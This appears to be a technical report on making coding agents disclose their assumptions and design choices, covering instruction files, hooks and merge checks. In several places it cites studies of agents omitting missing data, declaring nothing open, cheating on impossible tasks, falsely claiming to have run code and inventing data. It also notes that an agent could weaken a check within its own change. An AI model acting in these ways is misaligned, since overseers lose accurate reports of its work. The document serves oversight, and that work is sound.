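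Asking an agent to fill in a form seems to do little on its own to make it disclose gaps. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-Sol 100 logs of an agent's work, each ending with a question from the user. In every log, a database or similar tool had never returned the data needed to answer. The model answered without mentioning this in 73 cases. When it also had to fill in a structured record with a section for open items, it still left the problem out of 70 answers. It left the problem out of the records accompanying those answers too, and in 70 of the 100 records it declared that nothing remained open. Replacing the record with the instruction "Be honest in your response." cut the omissions to 9, although most of the other answers mentioned the gap and then used the old data anyway.

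The model could find the problem when asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for every log. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of omission, and the logs recorded work the model hadn't done. Rocchia also wrote the software that produced the record, so the result goes against the author's interest. The result suggests that a disclosure form should include a request for honesty and a few specific questions, such as "Which failures did you not test?" It also means that a reviewer shouldn't treat "Assumptions: none" as evidence that there were none.

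### Before, during and after coding

SATISFIX asks before the agent starts coding because the agent has made many of its choices by then but hasn't built on them. If an answer changes, the agent has to rewrite a paragraph of the plan rather than a day's worth of code. But SATISFIX asks only once, so it misses anything the agent decides later.

*EPISTEME* (2026) has the agent explain its actions throughout the task, using a harness that won't run a command until the model has declared what kind of action it is taking and why. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, the journal of these declarations exposed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs that passed. This is encouraging for conspicuous actions such as disabling a test, but the method would probably catch fewer design decisions. An agent can declare that it is editing a file to add a cache without explaining why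 it chose the value 60.

Writing reasons down during the work also protects them from compaction. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, an agent could still see after compaction that it had read a source file, but not what it had concluded from it.

By the end of the task, the agent may have lost the reasons for its choices or never had any. This is a problem because language models are good at producing reasons for decisions they took no part in. In Zhou and Shahin (2025), *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, five models gave reasons for architecture decisions that people had made. They produced 63% to 72% of the reasons that human experts gave, but only about 27% of what they wrote matched the experts' reasons. Some of the rest may have been sensible.

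*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows the same thing for choices the model itself makes. The researchers told models to choose one of ten options secretly. The models made no choice until they had to name one, and their explanations then fitted whichever option they had named. When the researchers put both a choice and a reason into the context beforehand, the models recovered that reason. A coding agent that writes down its reason when it makes a decision could likewise recover it later.

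A model's fluent self-criticism is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed authors' ages, learned the right answers and then explained their errors. DeepSeek V4 cited its own stereotyping far more often than the others, yet in separate blind trials it was the least accurate and most confident model. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model made its judgment.

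A disclosure at the end is still worth having, because some readers will never see the agent's notes. It should draw on notes from before and during the work where these exist. For anything else, O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* describes a useful rule, which was to have the model label every statement about its own behavior as either visible in the transcript or a guess. In the cache example, "I read the settings file before writing the cache" would be labeled as visible in the transcript, while "I chose 60 minutes to limit calls" may well be a guess. A labeled guess can still be wrong, but the reviewer knows to be careful with it.

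### The cost of asking for alternatives

Asking an agent which alternatives it considered is different from telling it to come up with some. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measured the effect of prompts that tell an agent to develop several approaches, compare them and build the best one. Across six large open models and 24 coding tasks, these prompts multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4. The agents came up with about 3.5 more candidate strategies per run, and developed and then discarded about three of them.

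Asking agents to consider several approaches did not improve test results. The success rate was 96.5% with the ordinary prompt and 95.2% with several approaches, and on easy tasks the agents considering several approaches went beyond the request about three times as often. However, agents already solved nearly all of these tasks with the ordinary prompt, and few tasks depended on decisions about the program's architecture, where comparing options should help most. The tests also would not have detected a benefit to maintainers.

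A field that requires three alternatives would push an agent to reason at length about alternatives, or to invent two of them at the end. Asking it to "list any alternatives you considered, or write 'none considered'" should add little more than the time it takes to write the answer. If the choice could be hard to reverse, such as how to store customers' payments, a real comparison is worth a few thousand extra words of reasoning, and the developer can require one before the agent writes any code.

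Evidence fields have a similar problem. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to give evidence for their answers to difficult exam questions without using tools. They often wrote filler such as "checked manually", and accuracy fell slightly. Asking for evidence helped when the agent had something to cite, such as a test it had run. The form should therefore accept only a test, a file or a log entry as a check.

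### Questions that lead to edits

When a developer asks a coding agent "Why did you use separate copies?", the agent may replace them with a shared cache instead of answering. AI Rabbit News describes a case in which the writer asked Claude why it had written a certain line, and Claude started changing the code. This is an anecdote, and there seem to be no measurements of how agents respond to neutral questions, but several studies have looked at complaints and repeated requests.

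In Bui's coding experiments, a simulated user complained about correct code. On one benchmark, Gemini models edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked agents to improve the same code. On one set of programs, Claude Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was necessary. An earlier study of developers at work, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), found that the agent immediately agreed with whatever the developer had said last. One participant who invited the agent to disagree learned new things about the code.

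In Bui's remedy, before reading the user's reply, the agent writes a private list of its main claims, the checks behind them, its confidence in each, and the options it rejected. It must then investigate if the complaint is specific, or keep the code and ask which case failed if the complaint is vague and it was confident. With this remedy, mistaken complaints led to edits less often, in 23% to 50% of cases.

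The timing of the list also mattered. In a related test, five Gemini models finished correct reports and calculations, then received a mistaken complaint. They spoiled 54.7% of the work without a list, 12.0% with a list written before the complaint, and 45.3% with the same list and rule applied after it. Agents that had already read the complaint tended to write a list that agreed with it.

Both results are a reason to get the disclosure before questioning the agent about it. The developer can also save the code first and ask in a mode that doesn't allow edits. "I'm not asking for a change. What did you assume about customers seeing different rates?" is a safer question than "Why on earth are there four caches?"

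### Rationales with checkable parts

All these methods rely on the agent to report its reasons. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) assumes that the agent is entirely untrustworthy. It asks the agent for a set of claims that, if true, would show that the code is adequate. The agent breaks the main claim into smaller ones until it reaches conjectures, which are statements that someone could check directly. Software checks whether the smaller claims establish the larger ones and verifies the conjectures it can. The rest go to the user as a checklist, and if every item holds, the code meets the specification.

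In one example, Alice wants a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering and explains each decision without sounding accusatory. Software can't easily check for an accusatory tone, so the agent splits the claim that the explanations aren't accusatory into two parts: the program can output only seven particular phrases, and none of them is accusatory. Software can confirm the first part from the code, and Alice only has to read the seven phrases to check the second.

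Other items are harder. Alice must also decide whether the weights for low, medium and high risk (1, 3 and 6) reflect good practice, and check that the agent's formal version of her request matches what she meant. In the paper's sample, she asked for an integer score, but the formal version allows any real number, so code that returned 7.25 could satisfy it. This looks a lot like a lowered standard, and only a careful reader of the checklist would catch it.

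For the exchange rate, the main claim might be that no customer pays at a rate more than 90 minutes old. One conjecture is that every path to a sale checks the rate's age, which software could verify. Another is that the provider's timestamps are accurate, which someone would have to confirm with the provider. These conjectures give a reviewer good questions to pursue even if the agent's stated reasons weren't its real ones, but the reviewer still can't tell whether the agent considered a shared cache. Murphy and colleagues are still building the system and haven't evaluated it.

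### Training a separate report

The company that trains a model can also reward it for reporting honestly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the training rewarded the confession for honesty separately from how well the model did the task, and that the confessions missed little of the misbehavior. With separate scores, an agent doesn't lose points for admitting that its code broke a requirement, as it could if one score covered both the code and the report.

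*Split Personality Training* raises the concern that honesty training could make a model worse at its ordinary work, because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work. The paper's method puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does the task.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further and trains a separate observer role that shares the model's weights. The observer answers questions about what the model did or would do, and training rewards answers that match the model's actual behavior. In one example, the model falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer reported that the model had not run the code.

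The researchers tested the observer on behaviors such as lying, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. They scored each method by how often it rated a case with the behavior above a case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, an existing honesty-training method 0.864, and asking the model directly 0.776. The honesty training was not the confession method, which was not compared with the observer here. The model was fairly small, and the cheating test had only 40 cases.

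No one has shown that either kind of training produces better accounts of design decisions. Rewarding accuracy requires a right answer, and the right answer to "Why 60 minutes?" usually isn't on record. A question such as "Would you have used a shared cache if the request had said that all customers must see the same price?" is easier to train on, because trainers can change the request, rerun the agent and see what it does.

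A model may also confess to things it hasn't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An agent with the same tendency might list a shared cache among its rejected alternatives even if it never considered one.

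## What an instruction file such as AGENTS.md can and cannot do

Few developers will type a request for assumptions and rejected alternatives at the start of every task. The obvious place for the request is an instruction file, a text file in the repository that the harness puts into the agent's context. Most coding agents look for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. A team can add a paragraph about disclosure to either file in a minute, and later sessions will start with it. Nobody seems to have measured how much more the agent then discloses.

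### How the text reaches the agent

AGENTS.md is a plain-text Markdown file. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that oversees the format, requires no particular fields, so a team can write whatever it likes under any headings. The harness copies the text into the model's context, along with the vendor's built-in instructions, the user's request and the files the agent has opened. It doesn't turn the rules into settings or checks.

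An instruction file can't confirm that the agent followed it. McMillan (2026) points out in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that a missed instruction may go unnoticed unless the team has other tools to catch it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need to block an action to write a hook instead.

Suppose the company with the exchange-rate service adds the line "List your assumptions in every pull request description." The agent may read it together with a vendor instruction to be concise and a developer message that ends "quick fix, keep it short". According to the foundation, an explicit request from the user overrides the file, and the AGENTS.md closest to the edited code overrides one further away. But the harness may leave the model to apply these rules. Claude Code joins the files it finds, from the top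 directory down, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

Tools also differ in which instruction files they load. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), a post on the foundation's site, lists Cursor, Amp, opencode, Warp, goose and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the tools that adopted the format after Codex. Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md until September 2026, according to *Claude Code Memory*, an independent reference page. By default, it now reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it.

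A disclosure rule can therefore disappear without anyone deleting it:

- If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer.
- Codex cuts off the combined instruction files at 32 KiB unless someone raises the limit.
- Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model sees it, so a template inside a comment never reaches the agent.
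- Some subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, begin without the project's instructions.

In Claude Code, the command `/context all` lists the files that loaded. This confirms only that the text is in the context.

The foundation's main claim for the format is that it is portable, so a team that uses three agents can maintain one file instead of three that drift apart. Griffiths also argues that AGENTS.md changes what agents do. Both Griffiths and Kearns (2026), in the foundation's own advice, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, call it guidance rather than enforcement.

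### What teams put in these files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The files were for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, with median lengths between about 335 and 535 words. The researchers sorted the contents of 332 of them into 16 categories by hand:

| Category | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
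| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| The agent's role and behavior | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

None of the 16 categories is about explaining decisions. Some files may contain a rule about this under development process or the agent's role, but such rules aren't common enough to have their own category. This fits the earlier finding that few files with a rule about pull request descriptions require the description to explain the motivation for a change.

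The files also tend to grow. Developers changed 59% to 67% of them more than once, depending on the tool. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three tools. Outdated rules probably accumulate this way, which is a problem because agents readily follow them.

### How reliably agents follow a simple rule

McMillan ran the most careful experiment on whether agents do what these files say. It used a very easy rule, which a script could check. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly because an internal audit system needed it. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agents produced 16,050 functions. None of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file had the comment, so the file was the reason for any that appeared in the other sessions.

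The main part of the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in a small web project. McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions.

| What varied | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
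| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

File length, contradictions, position and number of files made no detectable difference in the experiment. For length and contradictions, a separate statistical test favored "no effect" by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, since the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points. Anthropic advises keeping a file under 200 lines because, it says, longer files reduce adherence. The experiment doesn't support that claim for files of up to 500 lines, but some projects have much longer ones.

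The task affected compliance far more. Adding the comment was trivial, but agents did it for only about 83% of functions even when the task needed just one or two. The rate fell to 71% when they built an analytics page with about 15 functions, and to 45% when they reworked an existing sidebar with about 17. Only one task involved mainly existing code, so the experiment can't show that changing code is generally harder than writing it.

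Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment dropped by about 5.6%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% compliance means odds of 9 to 1. After ten more functions, the odds would be 9 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 5.06 to 1, which is a compliance rate of about 83.5%. Starting from 65%, which is closer to the experiment's average, compliance would fall to 51% over ten functions.

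McMillan cautions that the actual decline is uneven. The task that added a login system showed no overall decline, while on the analytics page the odds of adding the comment fell by about 17% with each function. In that page's component files (reusable pieces of a page), the agents added the comment to 98% of the early functions but only 14% of the late ones, while compliance in files for whole pages stayed high. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agents still added the comment 55% of the time after that. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis rather than planning to test for it, and its cause is unknown.

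Agents explicitly acknowledged the rule in 112 of the 1,150 main sessions that had a file, but 28% of functions in those sessions still lacked the comment. A statement such as "I'll follow the conventions in CLAUDE.md" therefore confirms that the agent read the conventions but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

The experiment used one prompt per session and models that Anthropic has since replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same downward trend, and its overall rate was 12.8 points below Sonnet's under the same conditions. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to the next.

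Evidence from real projects also shows uneven compliance. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from 268 repositories into scripts and ran them on 6,541 commits by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. This method can test only rules that leave evidence in the committed files. "Use this test framework" does, but "be candid about what you assumed" does not. (Broken constraints were also the most common problem in the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.)

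### Three ways a file could help

Studies seem to disagree about whether instruction files are worth having. One reports that they save time, another that they raise costs without improving results, and a third finds almost no effect. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate three outcomes: whether the agent follows the instructions, solves more tasks, and saves time or money.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code on two sets of tasks. The first had 300 tasks from popular projects without instruction files, and the second had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. In both sets, agents worked either without a file or with one generated by a model. In the second set, they were also tested with the developers' own file.

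*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects, with 288 scored runs. The agents got no instruction file, the whole file, or a set of reference pages to consult when needed.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026).

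| Study | Instructions followed | Tasks solved | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Generally yes | No significant change | Cost up by 20% and 23% on the two sets with generated files, and up with developers' files too |
| Khatri | Signs of it in one project | No measurable change | Mostly unchanged |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Not scored, apart from a check that 50 outputs looked reasonable | Median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |

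Gloaguen and colleagues have the clearest evidence that agents follow instructions in these files. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The pattern was similar for tools specific to one project. Mentioning a tool in the file can therefore strongly affect which commands an agent runs, even if agents don't follow a rule every time it applies.

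The two studies that measured task success agree. With the developers' files, success rose by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5 and 2 points on the two sets, which could also be chance. Success was about four points higher with developers' files than with generated ones, a statistically significant difference. McMillan's paper, from May 2026, describes the same study as finding that the files tend to reduce success, but the study's current version doesn't support this.

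Pass rates in Khatri's study also changed little with an instruction file. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without one and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. However, the study was too small to detect modest effects. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

Khatri's analysis of why agents failed is more useful. In the four near misses the paper describes, the agent didn't lack any project fact that a file could have supplied. In one, the code should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice. General project notes wouldn't have prevented it, but a reviewer might have seen the choice if the agent had disclosed it.

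The studies really conflict only on time and cost. Khatri suggests that the earlier ones disagreed because they used different agents, which struggle with different tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too. The kind of task and the measure probably matter more. Lulla and colleagues used changes of at most 100 lines and chose files that described the project's conventions and structure. Their agents wrote less with a file, but the median total of tokens read and written rose by 1.3%. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, and their agents ran more tests and searched more of the project when they had a file.

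An instruction can add to an agent's work or reduce it. One project in Khatri's study had an instruction file with a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt was about ten minutes shorter with the file. This result comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it only in a later analysis. A disclosure rule adds work, so it will probably cost a little more to run the agent with one.

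None of these studies scored the agents' reports. Their finding that instruction files don't raise the number of tasks solved doesn't count against using the files for disclosure, because an agent can pass every test whether or not it tells anyone that four processes keep separate exchange rates.

### When the existing code disagrees with the rule

The best evidence for instruction files comes from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*. They asked agents to add a feature to a small web service, where some detail could be implemented in two ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. The tests accepted both, so the choice was a design decision of the kind that usually goes unmentioned.

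With no similar code to copy, four agents from two vendors made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers then asked for something that no existing code did:

| Guidance in the request | Runs that did as asked and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
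| A written rule with a statement that it takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The written rule worked much better than the example, but only the rule included a sentence on which should take precedence. The example might have done better with the same sentence. In a second experiment, the rule worked in all 60 runs, whether it was in the request, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised successes from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

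An instruction file lets a team settle some choices for good. If the company later asks an agent to support a second currency pair, the agent will probably copy the existing code, including the separate copies and the 60 minutes that nobody chose. If the team has decided that all customers should see the same price, it can write in the file: "Keep exchange rates in the shared cache. This takes precedence over how the existing code does it."

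The rule in this study worked about 98% of the time, compared with about 63% for McMillan's comment. Different models and wording may explain part of the gap. Repetition probably matters too, since Zhu and colleagues' agents had to apply the rule to one new feature, while McMillan's often had to remember the comment for 15 functions or more. If so, a rule such as "record every decision as you make it" would probably fail more often, because an agent has to apply it repeatedly over a long session. A single list at the end is easier to remember, but by then the agent may have forgotten some of its reasons.

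### Why a disclosure rule is harder to follow

No published study seems to test whether telling agents to disclose their assumptions and rejected alternatives makes them do so. The closest is RepocomplianceBench, a benchmark described by Voria and colleagues, which tests whether four agents working on 106 issues follow projects' policies on AI contributions. Some of these policies require disclosure, but that usually means declaring that AI helped write the code, which an agent can do with one fixed sentence.

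McMillan's comment is also a fixed piece of text, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to write, and a script can check whether it is there. McMillan warns that the measured rates may not carry over to more demanding instructions. To list its assumptions, an agent has to identify them, judge which ones matter and state that it didn't check some of them. A script can detect the heading "Assumptions", but only someone who already knows what the code depends on can tell that an item is missing.

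An agent can therefore satisfy an instruction to include an assumptions section by writing "Assumptions: none", even when it has made some. The model in Rocchia's experiment usually gave this kind of answer although data was missing. A plain request for honesty worked much better there, so the wording matters. But even a well-worded rule can't point the agent to an assumption it hasn't examined, because that assumption isn't written down anywhere.

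A rule in AGENTS.md requiring the agent to state its assumptions and rejected alternatives is most likely to help when the agent has reasons it would otherwise leave out. If the rule also requires the agent to keep notes in a project file, some of those reasons may survive when the agent's context is compacted. The rule can't supply a reason the agent never had.

Partial compliance is especially misleading in a list. Suppose an agent makes five choices that deserve an entry but, as with McMillan's comment, includes only about 63% of them. The reviewer sees three sensible entries and can't tell that two are missing. An instruction file can reduce this risk by listing a fixed set of questions for the agent to answer. If the file lists three questions and the agent answers only two in the description, the reviewer can see that an answer is missing.

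### What to write

Kearns suggests a simple test for each instruction, which is whether knowing it would change what the agent does. "Follow the existing architecture" fails, because it doesn't name a rule. "`packages/core` must not import from `packages/ui`" passes. For the same reason, "explain your decisions" is a poor disclosure rule. Something like this is better:

> In the pull request description, answer these questions for every change that affects prices, stored data or an outside service: How old can data get? What happens when an outside service fails? What happens when several copies of the program run at once? Which failures did you not test? Then list the choices the request left open. For each, give what the program now does, what you assumed and how you checked it. "Not checked" is a good answer. Include alternatives only if you considered them. Otherwise write "none considered".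 Include all of this even if other instructions ask for a short summary.

The first three questions are the ones suggested earlier for choices like those in the exchange-rate example. The last sentence borrows the idea of stating priority from Zhu and colleagues, who tested it only against existing code. That sentence may not work against a vendor's built-in instructions, and a developer can still override it by asking for a short answer.

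The rest of the file should contain what the agent can't find elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues found that project overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. But when they removed all other documentation, generated instruction files improved success by 2.7% on average. The reasons for past decisions are good candidates for the file because they are often missing from both the code and the documentation. A reason can fit on one line, such as "The rate provider's contract allows 10 calls an hour (checked March 2026)."

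Rules that matter only in one part of the project can go in a file in that directory. Claude Code loads such a file when the agent first opens or edits something there, so the agent can see questions about the age of prices when it reaches the pricing code. But the agent may already have made the relevant choice by then, and a change elsewhere can also affect prices, so the general questions should stay in the main file.

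A team can test its own disclosure rule with little effort by taking an old change whose hidden choices it now knows, running the agent on the original request several times with and without the rule, and counting how many of those choices appear in the reports. Repeated runs matter because a single run of each can mislead. When Griffiths compared single runs on one task, the agent with AGENTS.md looked 44% slower, but over five runs of each, its median time was about 10% better. The team can repeat the test after a change of model to check whether a rule still works, and delete rules that no longer make a difference.

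Even an unreliable rule is probably worth having. McMillan's agents never added the comment without the file, but added it to most functions when they had the file. A disclosure rule that worked half as well would still give reviewers information they don't get now, and it takes only a paragraph to write. People on the team can also learn from the rule what to expect, so a reviewer who finds no answer to "What happens when an outside service fails?" knows to ask. For a change to how customers pay, though, a rule that the agent may ignore isn't enough, and the team also needs a hook or a merge check that works whether or not the agent follows the rule.

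## Requiring the disclosure and keeping it with the code

Hooks and merge checks can ensure that a disclosure exists before anyone merges the code, but not that it is complete or true. A team also has to keep the disclosure where people and agents will find it a year later.

### What each control can guarantee

A hook in the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's session. A team can set one to run when the agent tries to finish, check for a disclosure file, and send the agent back to work if there isn't one. This hook acts earlier than any other control, when the agent may still have its reasons in context. It can enforce disclosure only in sessions where it is installed and works. Plannotator (2026), a project that publishes guidance on coding agents, warns that a hook can use the wrong path. It advises testing every control with one action it should allow and one it should block.

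Git, the version control system that GitHub is built on, has its own hooks, which run when someone makes a commit. They work with any agent and are best for collecting things that already exist. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hook that copies the agent's session log into the commit, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to include it. However, Git doesn't install a project's hooks when someone clones the project, and anyone can skip them by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command.

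A pull request template fills the description box with headings for the author to complete. It doesn't guarantee that the author will complete them, because the author can delete the headings, and an agent that opens the pull request through GitHub's API supplies its own description instead of starting from the template. A template is still useful because a script can check for its fixed headings.

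That script can run as an automated check on each pull request, outside the developer's machine. On its own, the check only reports a failure. If the team protects the main branch and makes the check mandatory, GitHub blocks the merging of any change whose description the script rejects, unless someone with permission bypasses the rule. A protected branch can also require a person's approval, but a reviewer can approve a change without reading the disclosure.

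This arrangement has two gaps. When a pull request edits the check, GitHub by default runs the edited version, so an agent could weaken the check in the same change. A team can prevent this by requiring a particular person to approve changes to the check's files, as the Claude Code team does. GitHub also doesn't rerun the check when only the description changes, unless the team configures it to. Otherwise, someone could delete the disclosure after the check has passed.

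### A check for the exchange-rate service

This script looks for answers to the four questions suggested for the instruction file:

```python
import os, re, sys

QUESTIONS = [
    "How old can data get?",
    "What happens when an outside service fails?",
    "What happens when several copies of the program run at once?",
    "Which failures did you not test?",
]

body = os.environ["PR_BODY"]
answers = dict(re.findall(r"^### (.+?)\s*\n(.*?)(?=^### |\Z)",
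                          body, re.S | re.M))
missing = [q for q in QUESTIONS if not answers.get(q, "").strip()]
if missing:
    sys.exit("No answer to: " + "; ".join(missing))
```

It would have stopped the agent's original three-line report. It would also accept these four answers:

> The cache refreshes rates at regular intervals.
>
> The service handles provider errors gracefully.
>
> The cache works with any number of processes.
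>
> The tests cover all relevant scenarios.

The first three are vague enough to describe almost any cache. The fourth is false because no test covers an outage. A reviewer who read all four would still not know that two customers can see different prices.

Stricter rules are of limited help. A minimum length would block an honest "Not checked" and let the boilerplate through. The script could require a number in the first answer, but it would then accept "Rates are at most 60 minutes old", which is wrong. A rate that was 20 minutes old when the service fetched it is 80 minutes old by the next fetch, even if the provider never fails.

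A script can check more of an answer that cites something specific. If the agent names a test, for example, the script can confirm that the test exists and ran, but not that it covers the failure in question.

### Practice at Salesforce and Idaho National Laboratory

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, published by Salesforce, describes how a team at the company used agents to work on a tool for designing mobile apps. Before any coding began, the workflow required a specification that listed assumptions, unresolved questions and failure conditions as well as the required behavior.

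At first the agents sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including which command ran the tests. The team then separated lookups, which an agent can answer from the project's files or history, from judgments, which need a person. An agent that answered a lookup had to cite its evidence. A second agent checked the plan for dependencies that didn't exist, and a table called the compliance matrix linked each success criterion to code and a test. In the final review, a judge agent could lower a passing result but not raise a failing one.

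Pandey reports two pieces of work. The first was a control for disconnecting a property from a data field. A person had to answer only one question, which was whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part of it. The team chose to clear the whole value. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and tests before coding continued. The conflict would have been harder to spot if the assumption had not been written down.

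The feature ended with six commits and more than 4,500 passing tests. The second piece of work needed no human intervention. These figures describe how the process ran, with no comparison to similar work done without it. Nobody counted the assumptions that the specification missed. An agent that never interrupts anyone may have had no judgments to make, or it may have treated a judgment as something it could look up.

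Idaho National Laboratory works under stricter rules. Its program TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel, moves through the materials of a fusion plant and follows a nuclear industry quality standard. Bhave and colleagues used agents to add two test cases that compare the program with published experiments. Their framework requires each commit to record how much AI was involved and link to an issue with the design rationale. Session logs go into the repository, and a person other than the author must review the change.

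During long sessions the agent overlooked instructions in AGENTS.md, so the researchers recommend hooks for anything mandatory. Human review also proved useful. In one case, a person caught an omission that the agent had faithfully copied from the published model. In the other, the agent invented some of the data points it was supposed to read from a graph, without expressing any doubt. The researchers report observations from these two cases and don't measure how often the framework catches a problem. The Claude Code team's falling share of reverted changes remains the closest thing to an outcome measure.

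### Where to keep the reasons

A disclosure in a pull request description reaches the reviewer, but the description lives on GitHub, outside the project's files and git history. A later agent working from a copy of the code may never see it. There are four main places to keep the reasons for longer:

| Place | Effort | Staleness | Privacy | Length | Will a later agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
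| Code comment | Very low | Goes stale if someone changes the code and not the comment | Visible to anyone with the code | A line or two | Yes, if it opens that part of the file |
| Commit message | Low | Always matches its commit, but may not match today's code | Visible to anyone with the repository | About a dozen lines | Only if it searches the history |
| Decision record | Moderate, plus upkeep | Goes stale unless someone updates or replaces it | Visible to anyone with the repository | A few hundred words | If an instruction file points to it |
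| Session log | None, once a tool captures it | Accurate about the session, but not about later changes | May contain secrets and private remarks | Often hundreds of steps | Rarely, without a search tool |

*Lore* argues for recording reasons in commit messages because nobody can change the code in a commit without creating a new commit. This also makes a wrong reason hard to correct. *Lore* concedes that decision records work better for choices that affect many parts of a system.

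Opinions differ most about session logs. juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* argues that the reasoning behind a change now exists only in the session, and that decision records go stale if agents don't keep them in sync. Its author is building a product that stores sessions. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that dated prompts and the git history together can help determine why agents made each decision. This is too optimistic, because agents often leave the real cause of a choice out of their reasoning. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) instead calls for keeping decisions and their rationale in project files, because much of a long transcript may be dead ends.

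Measurements support the second view, at least for raw logs. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) tested how well different searches find the session behind a piece of work. A search scores 1 if the right session comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. In a collection of about 1,400 sessions, a plain word search of the raw logs averaged 0.005. Splitting the logs into separate messages raised this to 0.021, and the best search method reached about 0.31.

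Even the right session often didn't contain enough to answer a developer's question, because the reasons for a decision were spread over several sessions. Guo got better results by collecting every remark about a decision and having a model write an account of it, citing the source of each claim. On one young codebase, this method scored 0.83 out of 1 on whether the material was sufficient to answer the question, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for fetching single sessions. Adding poorly matched sessions made good answers worse. The test used only 15 questions per project, and Guo develops the tool.

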